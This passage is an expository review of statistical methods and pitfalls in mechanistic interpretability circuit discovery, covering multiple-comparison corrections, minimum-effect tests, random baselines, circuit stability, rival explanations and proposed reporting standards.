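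Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, separated their data in this way. They used 1,000 samples to find components that make a model claim to see an object that isn't in the picture. They used another 100 to choose how much to weaken those components, and 400 more to measure the result. Hallucinations fell by up to 76%, with at most a two-point loss of accuracy. Tuning didn't inflate this figure, because it used separate samples. But 76% is the result from the most successful case, so readers should expect a smaller reduction in a new model.

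Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) also had to choose the threshold below which ACDC removes an edge. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, they studied how five Pythia models copy a word from earlier in a sequence, and whether the models use different circuits for rare and common words. For each model, they tried 11 thresholds on a control set that mixed words of all frequencies, then applied the chosen one to every frequency group and scored the resulting circuits on held-out sequences. Tuning the threshold separately for each group could have created differences between the circuits.

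### Metrics, prompts and thresholds nobody counts

A researcher may correct for 144 heads but still try several ways of scoring them. Four metrics, three thresholds and two sets of prompts give 24 possible analyses. If these were independent and there was no real effect, the probability of at least one being significant at 0.05 would be 71%. The analyses would overlap, so the true probability is lower, but a reader who sees only one can't correct for the other 23. The same problem can arise when a researcher runs only a few analyses and stops as soon as the result looks right, because they would have continued if it had looked wrong.

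The largest-score method can account for the options if the researcher recorded them. The researcher has to score each null run with every metric, threshold and prompt set, rescale the scores to make them comparable, and keep the run's largest score. This isn't possible when the choices were informal, such as dropping a prompt because the result "looked noisy".

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how much such choices matter for the indirect object identification task in GPT-2 small. The study varied seven choices, including the search method, the type of ablation, the metric and the cut-off for keeping edges, and took every option from a published implementation. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of where in the network the behaviour is located and how many components it involves.

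Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the circuits, was that the behaviour is in early layers and spread over many components. The second most common, from 28.5%, was that it is in late layers and involves few components. A researcher could have published either statement using only choices already made in published work.

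The choice of metric affected disagreement the most, but when Mahale compared only circuits found with the same metric, they still disagreed 59.4% of the time. Fixing any other single choice lowered disagreement by about three percentage points or less, and fixing the random seed, which determined the sample of prompts, made almost no difference. Rerunning an analysis with several seeds is therefore a poor test of whether its conclusion depends on the researcher's choices.

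Part of the disagreement comes from circuit size, since larger circuits get different statements almost automatically. Among circuits of the same size, the disagreement rate was 27.5%, compared with 42.3% for random circuits, so the searches found something more consistent than chance. The 73.2% may overstate how much real researchers would disagree, because the study weights every combination equally, including ones that few people would choose. The study covers one model and one task.

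Mahale does not calculate p-values across the combinations because they form a designed grid, not an independent sample. Dividing a significance threshold by 15,840 would make little sense for the same reason. The alternative is to publish how the conclusion varies across all the reasonable options.

Another remedy is advance registration, where researchers publish their hypotheses, metric, prompts and thresholds before running the main analysis. Mahale did this with a time-stamped plan and wrote two abstracts beforehand, one for each possible outcome. The plan set a threshold for one comparison, between how often the statements differed and how often the circuits behaved differently. The result met the threshold, but mainly because of circuits in a limited range of sizes. Mahale reports both the test and this qualification, either of which would have been easy to leave out without a plan.

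Registering a plan is less convincing for a study of a small language model than for a drug trial. A circuit search may take minutes, so a researcher could run it privately, see the result and register the plan afterwards. The time stamp shows only that the plan is older than the published run. A test of the claim on a model or dataset created after the researcher wrote the plan would be stronger evidence, as would a test by another group.

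A plan can also leave room for exploration. A researcher can try anything on one half of the data, then write down one analysis and run it once on the other half.

### When every component has an effect

One objection to all these tests is that their null hypothesis is almost never true. The parts of a network are so closely connected that ablating nearly any head will change the output a little. With enough prompts, the effect of nearly every head becomes statistically significant. Correcting for multiple comparisons won't prevent this, because these results aren't false positives.

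Suppose ablating a head lowers the logit difference by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 across sentences. With 100 sentences, the standard error is 0.1, ten times the effect, so nobody would notice it. With 100,000 sentences, the number Wang and colleagues used to measure GPT-2 small's average logit difference of 3.56, the standard error is about 0.003. The effect is then more than three standard errors from zero, although it is only 0.3% of the model's average logit difference.

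Makou and colleagues found this pattern in MLP neurons. Depending on the model, 62% to 68% of them responded differently to words of different frequency at p < 0.01, compared with about 1% expected by chance. The differences are therefore mostly real, but a test that picks out two-thirds of all neurons does little to identify which ones matter.

The solution is to change the null hypothesis. In a minimum-effect test, the researcher decides in advance on the smallest effect that would matter, δ, and tests whether the true effect is larger than that:

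z = (measured effect − δ)/standard error.

If δ is 0.1 logits, the head with an effect of 0.01 will fail however many sentences the researcher uses. A head with a measured effect of 0.12 fails with 1,000 sentences (z ≈ 0.6) and passes with 100,000 (z ≈ 6.3). More data now help the test separate important heads from unimportant ones, instead of making every head's effect significant.

Many studies instead use a less strict test, which requires only that the effect differ significantly from zero and that its measured size exceed some minimum. With 1,000 sentences, the head with a measured effect of 0.12 would pass, since 0.12 is almost four standard errors above zero and larger than the minimum of 0.1. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.18, so the true effect could well be below the minimum.

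Liu and colleagues used a rule of this type. They compared each attention and MLP layer's effect on correct answers with its effect on hallucinated ones, and counted the layer as part of the circuit if the difference passed a Benjamini–Hochberg correction and exceeded 0.3 standard deviations (Cohen's d). Even so, 48 of the 64 layers tested in one model and 26 of 72 in another qualified. The models hallucinated on roughly 13% of samples, so a measured difference of 0.3 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1 to 0.5, which leaves the membership of borderline layers uncertain. The broad conclusion doesn't depend on the exact cut-off, because cut-offs of 0.25 and 0.35 gave the same two groups of components.

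Choosing δ takes judgement, and a researcher who chooses it after seeing the results can make any head pass or fail. One option is to base δ on the claim being tested. If the claim is that a head is a main cause of a behaviour, a δ of 1% of the behaviour is clearly too low.

#### Using other components as the reference

Researchers can also compare a component's effect with the effects of ordinary components. Ranking all 144 heads isn't enough, because seven will always be in the top 5%, even if no head is special. Researchers should choose the heads on one set of prompts and compare them with randomly chosen heads on another set.

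*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses this kind of comparison for activation patching. The researchers copied the activations of the circuit's heads from a donor prompt into another prompt and measured how far this restored the behaviour. They credited the circuit only if the effect was larger than both the effect of patching the same number of random heads outside the circuit and the effect of using a donor prompt with the same rule but different words. The random heads all came from outside the set that an earlier test had found significant, which makes them a weaker control than heads drawn from the whole network.

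Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 circuits with 100 random sets of the same number of edges, and every circuit did better than all 100. A Monte Carlo test would give each circuit a p-value of 1/101, or about 0.0099. All 75 would pass a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, but none would pass Bonferroni, which would require 1,499 random sets for each circuit. The size of the gap between the circuits and the random sets matters more here than the correction. The random sets almost never solved the task, partly because the researchers didn't require the edges to connect, so any working path through the network would have beaten them.

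Testing a difference only against zero can also exaggerate how specialised circuits are. Makou and colleagues took the edges that appeared only in one frequency group's circuit, added them to the edges that all groups shared, and measured the gain in accuracy. In all five models, the gain was significantly larger for the group the edges came from than for the other groups (p ≤ 0.028), but only by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. The same edges raised accuracy across all groups by 12 to 76 points, depending on the model.

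They then repeated the test with other types of ablation. With mean ablation, the advantage was not significant in any model, and with zero ablation it was at most 1.2 points. Zero ablation also almost entirely stopped the larger models' circuits from working, which left little room for a difference. Makou and colleagues conclude that they have no reliable evidence of specialisation. They also report that their test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model. Readers need this figure to judge whether the effect is negligible or the experiment was too small to detect it.

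### What recent circuit papers correct for

Liu et al. and Makou et al. both use the Benjamini–Hochberg method at a 5% false discovery rate. This suits Liu et al.'s first step, which selects components for later experiments. Shi et al. use the Bonferroni correction when testing whether each edge of a circuit is necessary.

Makou and colleagues also list how many tests they ran. In their analysis of how well the circuits work, 38 of 160 tests were significant after correction. These included all six comparisons with random circuits but none of the 20 tests for differences in circuit quality. They also ran 371 tests of circuit structure and 88 of internal representations. A reader who saw only the significant results would probably have guessed that they ran far fewer tests.

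In an extra experiment with very rare words, they report uncorrected p-values as low as 0.0001 but call them exploratory. The 18 observations behind each value came from only three independently generated sets of sequences, so they were not independent of each other. The advantage they were testing was positive in all three sets for every model, but if each set counts as one observation, the lowest possible p-value is 1/2³, or 0.125. Correcting for the number of tests could not have fixed this, because the error was already in each p-value.

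## Published circuits put to the test

Shi and colleagues applied statistical tests to six circuits from earlier papers. Two were planted in Tracr networks, one to reverse a sequence and one to compute the fraction of "x" tokens. The other four came from trained transformers: the indirect object identification (IOI) and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small, the docstring circuit, and an induction circuit in a two-layer transformer. The induction circuit continues text that has appeared before, for example by completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley".

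### Three strict tests

An ideal circuit does the task as well as the full network, contains everything the network uses for it, and has no unnecessary edges. Shi and colleagues turned each of these three properties into a null hypothesis, so a circuit passes a test if the data don't reject the null.

The equivalence test compares the circuit's score with the full network's on every input. If the two are equally good, each should score better on about half the inputs. The null hypothesis is that the circuit scores better on 40% to 60% of inputs.

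This test counts wins and ignores their size, which can give odd results. Of the three hypothetical circuits compared earlier, circuit C recovered 140% of the logit difference on half its inputs and 40% on the other half, so it would win exactly half the time and pass. Circuit A would fail because it recovered 90% on every input and so would never win. Any circuit that leaves out a small but consistently helpful contribution will fail for the same reason.

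For the independence test, Shi and colleagues ablated the circuit and ran the rest of the network. If the circuit contained everything relevant, the remainder's score on an input should not help predict the full network's score on it. They measured the statistical dependence between the two sets of scores, then shuffled one set many times to see how much dependence arises by chance.

The minimality test works on one edge at a time:

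1. Remove the edge from the circuit and measure the average change in the score.
2. Add a random path to the original circuit, remove one of the newly added edges, and measure the change again. Since the added path is probably irrelevant, this shows how much removing an unimportant edge changes the score.
3. Repeat step 2 with 1,000 random edges, or 10,000 for the two GPT-2 circuits.
4. Call the circuit's edge superfluous if there is strong evidence that its effect exceeds fewer than 90% of these reference effects.

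One superfluous edge is enough for the whole circuit to fail.

| Circuit | Inputs on which the circuit beats the network | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, reversal | Identical by design | Pass | Pass (p = 1.000) | Pass |
| Tracr, fraction of "x" | Identical by design | Pass | Pass (p = 1.000) | Pass |
| Induction | 3% | Fail | Pass (p = 0.669) | Pass |
| Docstring | 10% | Fail | Fail (p = 0.01) | Pass, but see below |
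| IOI | 24% | Fail | Fail (p = 0.01) | Fail |
| Greater-than | 7% | Fail | Fail (p = 0.000) | Fail |

The planted circuits pass every test, as they should, but they pass the equivalence test only by default. That test counts how often the circuit or the network scores higher, and here their scores are always identical, so there are no differences to count.

The induction circuit passed the independence test, but this is also weak evidence, because the dataset had only 40 sequences and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often this test and the equivalence test miss a real difference. The p-value of 0.000 for greater-than comes from dividing by the number of shuffles without adding one, which Phipson and Smyth criticise.

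The paper contradicts itself about the docstring circuit. The circuit passes the minimality test according to the main text, but according to an appendix, only the induction and Tracr circuits pass, and fewer than half of the docstring circuit's edges differ significantly from the reference edges.

The caption of the main results table also appears to be wrong. According to the caption, a tick means that the test rejected the null hypothesis. But the Tracr circuits have ticks for independence with p-values of 1.000, which can't be rejections, and in the appendix, retaining this null counts as a pass. The ticks must therefore mean "retained". Shi and colleagues' NeurIPS version has the same caption, so a reader who relied on it would get every result backwards.

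### Which mistake the correction prevents

Shi and colleagues apply a Bonferroni correction to the minimality test, where the null hypothesis is that an edge matters. A false positive therefore means calling a useful edge superfluous, and the correction makes this mistake rarer. It doesn't protect against spurious edges, which stay in the circuit unless the test finds strong evidence against them. In a typical search for important components, the null hypothesis is instead that a component doesn't matter, so the correction makes it harder to declare one important.

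Suppose a circuit has 100 edges and the researcher compares each with 1,000 reference edges. Without a correction, an edge counts as superfluous if its effect exceeds fewer than about 88% of the reference effects. Correcting for 100 edges lowers the cut-off to about 87%, so an edge at 87.5% would be superfluous without the correction but stays in the circuit with it. The cut-off falls further as the number of edges grows, which makes the test slightly more lenient on each edge of a larger circuit.

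To guard against spurious edges, a researcher would have to reverse the null hypothesis and require evidence that each edge matters. In the same example, an edge would then need to exceed about 93% of the reference effects. If an edge exceeds between 87% and 93% of them, the data don't show whether it is superfluous or belongs in the circuit.

The correction makes little practical difference to the IOI and greater-than circuits, which failed even with it. To see how much the circuits' superfluous edges matter, Shi and colleagues removed edges one after another, starting with those that had the smallest effect. They could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and about 50% of the greater-than circuit's with little change in faithfulness. For IOI, faithfulness sometimes improved as they removed more edges, possibly because some heads push against the right answer.

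### Better than random circuits

A circuit can fail all three strict tests and still be a real discovery. Shi and colleagues therefore also tested whether each circuit is more faithful than 100 random circuits. They built these from random paths from the input to the output, so the edges connect.

The null hypothesis is that the published circuit beats at most 90% of random circuits. To reject it at the 0.05 level with 100 random circuits, the published circuit must beat at least 96 of them. All four discovered circuits passed this test against random circuits of their own size and against much larger ones. The induction and docstring circuits passed against random circuits with 30% of the network's edges, and the IOI and greater-than circuits passed against random circuits with 90% of the edges.

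The 90% figure is less impressive than it sounds. Suppose a task depends on 50 particular edges, and a random circuit keeps each edge with probability 0.9. The chance that it keeps all 50 is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If losing even one of them damages performance on the task, nearly every random circuit will do badly despite its size. The comparison shows that not just any circuit of this size would work, but another equally good circuit could still exist.

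Shi and colleagues looked for signs that a model could do the same task by a route other than the published circuit. If the published circuit is the only route, a random circuit should match its faithfulness about as often as it happens to contain the whole published circuit. If random circuits match it more often, some must be using another route. The match rate was closer to the expected rate for the induction circuit than for the docstring circuit.

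They also reversed the comparison and measured how much knocking out a circuit damages the network. For all four tasks, knocking out the published circuit did more damage than knocking out a random circuit drawn from the edges outside it. But when the random circuits could include edges from anywhere in the network, knocking out the docstring circuit no longer did clearly more damage than knocking out a random one.

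For the IOI and greater-than tasks, Shi and colleagues found that knocking out the whole network did less damage than knocking out the published circuit alone. This happened when they replaced activations with values from a corrupted sentence, but not when they replaced them with zeros. They conclude that knockout damage isn't enough to judge a circuit.

### How the score depends on the ablation

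That result is one example of how a circuit's score depends on the ablation method. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, tested several reasonable variations of the method on the IOI circuit, the docstring circuit and a circuit for recalling facts about sports players. Small variations often changed the faithfulness scores significantly.

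Makou and colleagues measured how much a circuit's apparent accuracy depends on the choice between edge-level and source-level evaluation, which papers rarely discuss. Suppose a head sends its output to 50 later components, and the circuit includes only one of those connections. An edge-level evaluation ablates the other 49, while a source-level evaluation leaves all 50 intact because the head belongs to the circuit. In their study of how Pythia models copy words, source-level evaluation raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A circuit's diagram can therefore show far fewer connections than the researcher left intact during the test.

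### How the circuit depends on the data and settings

The analysis also affects which edges the circuit includes. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample, like an average in an opinion poll, and ask how much the circuit would change with another sample.

The first experiment patched single edges in GPT-2 small and measured the effect of each one exactly. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across inputs was often close to half its mean. Most circuit searches use faster approximations, such as edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effect of patching from gradients. With EAP, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

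An edge's effect can vary between inputs and still have a reliable average. If the effect's standard deviation equals its mean, averaging over 1,000 independent inputs gives a standard error of about 3% of the mean. But a circuit search keeps or discards whole edges, so when many edges have averages near the cut-off, small errors can change which ones it keeps.

To measure this, Méloux and colleagues used a bootstrap. They created 100 new datasets by drawing inputs at random from the original one, so that some inputs appeared several times and others not at all, and searched for a circuit in each. They compared the circuits using the Jaccard index,

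J = number of edges in both circuits / number of edges in at least one.

Across three models and three tasks, the average index was 0.561. Two circuits of 100 edges each with that index share about 72 edges. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum of 0.8, or about 89 shared edges, for calling a circuit stable. The circuits for the two Llama models, which have about a billion parameters each, varied more than those for GPT-2 small.

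Many of these circuits were also unfaithful. On average, they gave a different answer from the full model on 44% of inputs, so some of the instability may come from searches that never found a good circuit.

The same caution applies to the paper's most striking figures, which come from changing the settings of the search. On IOI in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, the overlap between two circuits fell to 0.071. But the circuits had only nine and six edges, so this overlap means they shared one edge. It also isn't surprising that the circuits for this task differ from each other, since the predictions of all seven differed from the model's on at least 69% of inputs.

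The greater-than results are stronger evidence. Six of the seven settings gave circuits that disagreed with the model on only about 20% of inputs, but their overlap with a 28-edge reference circuit was as low as 0.086. The circuit with the lowest overlap had ten edges, so its overlap could not have exceeded 10/28, or 0.36, even if the reference had contained all ten. But the reference contained only three of them, and neither circuit was noticeably less faithful than the other.

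#### A more stable search

Some of this instability is avoidable. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, improved a popular version of EAP called EAP-IG, which changes the input from corrupted to clean in small steps and records the gradient at each one. EAP-IG scores an activation as

total change in the activation × average gradient.

Their method, CEAP, instead adds up

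gradient at each step × change in the activation during that step.

Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 9 in the first of two steps, where the gradient is 1, and from 9 to 10 in the second, where the gradient is 0. This raises the output by 9. CEAP gives 1 × 9 + 0 × 1 = 9, while EAP-IG gives 10 × 0.5 = 5, because it gives the two steps equal weight. When Wu and colleagues searched for circuits using different samples of 1,000 inputs, CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more.

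#### One task, several circuits

Even with better scoring, circuits differed between sentence templates. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that test whether GPT-2 small matches a verb to its subject. The prompts fell into two groups of templates, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges between groups. IOI and greater-than circuits also varied with the template.

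A circuit found by averaging over all the templates may therefore be a blend of several mechanisms. Wu and colleagues also argue that finding a circuit that covers the whole task "may be challenging", because people can express a task in countless templates. The abstract of *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* on the website of ICML, a machine learning conference, uses the stronger word "impossible".

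The evidence doesn't support the word "impossible". There may be countless templates, but the verb prompts produced only two groups of circuits, and a model might handle all the templates with a manageable number. Nobody knows how that number grows as researchers add templates.

It is also unclear how much rewording matters in general. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier version of a paper by Méloux and colleagues as showing that paraphrased prompts can produce dramatically different circuits. In the 2026 version, circuits from paraphrased prompts have an average overlap of 0.799, well above the 0.561 for bootstrap samples. The two averages cover different tasks, because Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase the subject–verb prompts, where Wu and colleagues found their clearest split.

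#### Failures that come from the formula

Some apparent failures have a harmless explanation. Wu and colleagues measure a circuit's unfaithfulness on one input as

U = |1 − change in the circuit's output / change in the full model's output|,

where each change is the difference between the clean and the corrupted input. For one verb prompt, U was 0.267 for a circuit with 31 edges and rose to around 80 when they allowed more edges, although adding edges should bring a circuit closer to the full model.

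Very large values of U usually come from a denominator close to zero, meaning that the full model's output barely changes. If the full model's output changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, U is 20, although the difference is only 0.2. If they change by 0.8 and 0.5, the difference is larger, at 0.3, but U is only 0.375. Searching for a circuit's worst inputs with a ratio like this will mostly find inputs that have little effect on the full model's output. Papers should report the absolute difference alongside the ratio.

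### Different circuits that work alike

Two circuits that share few edges may still work the same way. Makou and colleagues tested this with their 75 word-copying circuits. In each Pythia model, they had searched for a circuit three times in each of four word-frequency bands, and three times in a mixture of all frequencies.

In the largest model, circuits from different frequency groups had an average overlap of 0.366, compared with 0.385 for repeated searches within the same group. The repeated searches are a negative control, since words of the same frequency shouldn't need different mechanisms. The gap of 0.019 was statistically significant, but nearly all the difference between the circuits would have appeared without any change in frequency. Without the control, the low overlap between groups would have looked like evidence that the model copies rare and common words in different ways.

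The circuits were also largely interchangeable. In the four larger models, the edges that most groups shared alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Only 1% to 2% of the edges specific to one group appeared in all three searches for that group. Swapping internal activations between rare-word and common-word inputs also gave no sign of separate mechanisms.

The largest model was a notable exception to the interchangeability. Its circuits found on the less frequent words were 92.1% accurate on the more frequent ones, but those found on the more frequent words were only 71.7% accurate on the less frequent ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to size, because the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the edges in the common-word circuits. In a smaller study of subject–verb agreement, the rare-word circuits weren't consistently larger, and the asymmetry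 didn't reappear.

As a positive control, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue meant the network should copy an answer from the prompt, and another meant it should use a memorised answer instead. In six of these networks, ablations confirmed that the rules depended on different components. The same analysis then showed differences in both the edges and the behaviour of the circuits, so it can detect separate mechanisms when they exist.

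These results don't show that Wu and colleagues' template circuits are interchangeable too, because changing the template alters the sentence's structure and changing a word's frequency doesn't. Wu and colleagues describe patching a circuit from one prompt into another to encourage plural verbs, after which the model favoured singular verbs instead. One case isn't enough to establish whether the circuits are interchangeable, but testing each template's circuit on the other templates could be.

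### Rival explanations that pass every control

An explanation based on a circuit could be wrong even if the circuit is stable, outperforms every random circuit and passes a corrected significance test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a network that has two pathways, A and B, and whose output is Y = A or B.

Suppose both pathways, A and B, compute the correct answer, 1 for yes and 0 for no. One researcher finds A and claims that it alone produces the output. Another finds B and makes the same claim about B. The usual way to test the first claim is to ablate everything outside the circuit, which here means setting B to 0. The output is still right on every input. The second claim passes the same test with A set to 0.

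None of the three safeguards would expose the mistake. Neither explanation fails on ordinary inputs, so there would be no failures to report. The method would pass its negative control because a randomised network would contain neither pathway. The result is perfectly consistent across inputs, so with enough of them it would remain significant after correction for any number of components.

Interventions on one pathway at a time do separate the rivals, provided the rest of the network keeps running:

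| Intervention | Prediction of "A alone" | Prediction of "B alone" | Prediction of "A or B" | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, right answer 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set A to 0, right answer 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set B to 0, right answer 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set A to 1, right answer 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set B to 1, right answer 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each single-pathway explanation makes two wrong predictions, and "A or B" makes none. The last two rows show that each pathway can produce the output. A researcher who only switched pathways off would see no effect from either, much as the IOI circuit's backup heads hid the contribution of its name movers.

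Shi and colleagues' independence test would also detect this mistake. With A knocked out, B still gives the right answer, so the score of the remaining network still tracks that of the full network. The IOI and greater-than circuits failed this test, which may mean that other parts of GPT-2 small can do some of the same work.

#### Counting the rivals

With two pathways, a researcher can list the rival explanations by hand. In a 2025 study summarised by Makou and colleagues, Méloux and colleagues listed them systematically for small networks trained on Boolean functions, which turn true-or-false inputs into a true-or-false output. They found many rivals of three kinds: circuits that made no errors, interpretations of the same circuit, and algorithms that passed causal tests on the same network. The number of rivals grew sharply with network size.

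An invented network with four neurons shows how this happens. It answers yes if exactly one of its two inputs is true. Its output is ½N1 − N2 + ½N3 + ½N4, and any value above ¼ counts as a yes.

| True inputs | N1 | N2 | N3 | N4 | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| First only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Second only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

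The four neurons can form 15 circuits. If we set the neurons outside each circuit to zero, six of the 15 give the right answer on all four inputs. Two of the six are minimal, meaning that removing either neuron causes errors. One consists of N1 and N2, and the other of N3 and N4, so they share no neurons.

The two circuits also suggest different algorithms. In one, N1 and N2 check that at least one input is true but not both. In the other, N3 detects when only the first input is true, and N4 when only the second is. There are only four possible input combinations, so collecting more data can't decide between the circuits.

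Even a single circuit has more than one interpretation. N1 could be counting the true inputs, or it could be signalling that at least one is true, in which case the difference between 1 and 2 is irrelevant. In the circuit with N2, replacing a 1 with a 2 never changes the answer, so no swap between inputs can show which description is right.

Recording the network's numerical output, and not just its answer, would rule out some of the rival explanations. When exactly one input is true, the full network outputs 1, but each minimal circuit alone outputs only ½. A researcher would then see that each circuit supplies half the output and that the network uses both. In a language model, however, nobody can list all the circuits, let alone all the interpretations of each.

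An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the available evidence. Méloux and colleagues (2026) point out that unstable circuits don't prove a lack of identifiability, because some of the instability may disappear with more data or a better search. Stable circuits don't prove identifiability either. If pathways A and B did the same job, a search that always tried A first would return A every time, with a Jaccard index of 1, and would never show that B was an alternative.

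## Reporting standards and the case against them

Researchers can report which rival explanations their experiments tested, so that readers know which ones remain. Several groups have proposed standards for such reports. Fuller reporting can't rule out the remaining explanations, however, so a researcher who has found pathway A may still have missed an equally good pathway B.

### What the proposals require of authors

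*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a simplified model that answers questions about a network, such as how ablating a particular head would change the output. The error of an explanation e is

L(e) = average over all questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q),

where D measures how far apart the two answers are. The error depends on the questions, as the network with two pathways shows. Let D be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. On unmodified inputs, "A alone", "B alone" and "A or B" all have an error of 0. On the five tests in the earlier table, four of which were interventions, the first two explanations have an error of 2/5, or 0.4, while "A or B" still has an error of 0.

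The paper's workflow has six steps for an author:

1. State the behaviour, the inputs, the questions, the kinds of explanation allowed and the measure of error.
2. Report the error that remains for the chosen explanation.
3. Work out whether the evidence singles out one explanation, and if not, report all the survivors.
4. Report how much the result varies with the seed, the dataset and the choices made in the analysis.
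5. Compare the result with null models.
6. State whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, and which alternatives remain.

Authors can leave out the formula, but they must report the null models, the uncertainty and the scope. They could still choose questions that favour their preferred explanation, but readers would see which questions they chose.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, focus on causal claims. They want the abstract to state whether a claim is causal and what kind of evidence identifies the cause. The main text would list the assumptions behind the claim and, for each one, give a test, an analysis of what happens if it fails, or a description of the finding that would count against it. For the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, one assumption is that patching does not activate parallel pathways. Readers would want this assumption stated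 because the circuit has backup heads that take over when the name movers are disabled.

Lan and colleagues propose a process instead of a fixed list. Researchers would post replications, negative results and criticisms on a shared platform at any time, and the community would turn recurring lessons into guidelines. Software would trace each claim to the experiments and assumptions it depends on. As an example of what the platform could preserve, they cite a comment on the forum LessWrong by someone who retested the IOI circuit with causal scrubbing and recovered only a fraction of the original logit difference. A reader of the 2022 paper would not know about this result.

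They also describe an imaginary audit of a model that labels patients' symptoms as urgent or not. The study passes every check until the auditors look at its metric, the probability of the label "urgent". Suppose that patching a component raises this probability from 20% to 30% and the probability of "non-urgent" from 20% to 35%, with both labels gaining probability that had been on irrelevant words. By the study's metric, the component appears to favour "urgent". But the logit difference between the labels, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, falls from 0 to ln(30/35), or about −0.15, so the component slightly favours "non-urgent".

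Sharkey and colleagues focus more on how researchers test an explanation than on what a paper contains. They want researchers to treat every description of a component as a hypothesis, and they list ways to check it. A good explanation should predict the effects of interventions and the network's unusual failures. Researchers might also build a replacement for part of the network by hand, or try the method on a network whose mechanism they already know. The most demanding test is whether the explanation helps more than rival approaches on practical tasks that aren't cherry-picked.

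### What the MIB benchmark scores

A benchmark takes some of these decisions away from the author. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) has four tasks: IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. Each input has a fixed corrupted counterpart, so researchers can't choose the counterpart that gives the best score. A private test set for IOI contains names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

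One track compares methods for finding circuits. For a circuit C containing a share k of the network's edges, faithfulness is

f(k) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is the logit difference, N is the full network and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. The benchmark measures f at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and calculates two scores. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under f, and higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between f and 1, and zero is best. If a method's circuits recovered 140% of the logit difference at every size, its CPR would be 1.4 and its CMD 0.4, so CPR rewards overshooting and CMD penalises it.

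Both scores depend mostly on large circuits. Suppose one method needs 1% of the edges to match the network and another needs 5%, and both recover nothing with fewer. Their CMDs would be about 0.01 and 0.05, a difference of only 0.04, even though a fivefold difference in circuit size matters a lot to someone trying to understand the circuit.

The random circuits in this track had a CMD of 0.68 to 0.75, compared with 0.00 to 0.22 for the best method overall, a version of edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. Some methods did worse than random. Information flow routes, a method that doesn't intervene on the network, had a CMD of 0.84 on IOI in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.74 for the random circuits. On a network with a planted circuit, patching each edge exactly gave an AUROC of 0.28, compared with 0.44 for random scores. Mueller and colleagues used only three random draws, so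 a Monte Carlo test could not give a p-value below 0.25, but most of the gaps are so large that this hardly matters.

The second track tests whether features in the activations behave like a variable in a proposed algorithm. None of its five baselines is random. The simplest swaps the entire activation vector. On the easier science questions, this controlled the model's answer with 100% accuracy at the best layer of both models tested, so a perfect score on this test is not evidence that a method has found a specific feature. For the position of the right answer in the list, swapping the whole vector scored 74% and 72%, while a method trained to find the right directions scored 88% and 84%.

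A randomised network would be a useful addition to this track, because the rules allow non-linear features, and Sutter and colleagues showed that non-linear maps can fit an algorithm to a network that has learned nothing. The track also excludes inputs that the model gets wrong, so it doesn't test whether an explanation covers the model's mistakes.

The proposals differ in how far they cover the three safeguards:

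| Proposal | What the explanation misses | Negative controls | Number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* | Remaining error and surviving rivals | Null models | Names missing corrections as a problem, but has no separate step for them |
| Lan and colleagues | Random or full data, with negative cases | Random models and scrambled labels | Not among the example guidelines |
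| Sharkey and colleagues | Predictions of unusual failures | Comparison with other approaches | Not covered |
| Mueller and colleagues | Distance from the full model's score | Random circuits in one track | Not covered |
| Lin and Liu | What changes if an assumption fails | Not required | Not covered |

The last column is the weakest, although authors could fill it by stating one number, the number of components they tested.

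### Reporting rules in other fields

Lan and colleagues point to two precedents from biology and medicine. MIAME, published in 2001, lists the minimum information that researchers must report about a microarray experiment, which measures the activity of many genes at once. It is meant to let others interpret, repeat and compare the results. GRADE is a system for rating the certainty of medical evidence. Psychologists responded to failed replications with reforms that included registered reports, in which a journal reviews the question and planned analysis before the results exist.

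An interpretability version of MIAME would require researchers to report their prompts, ablation values, metric and code, but a study could report all of these and still lack a null model. A rating system like GRADE could mark the study down for that omission, and a registered report would commit researchers to a null model before they ran the experiment.

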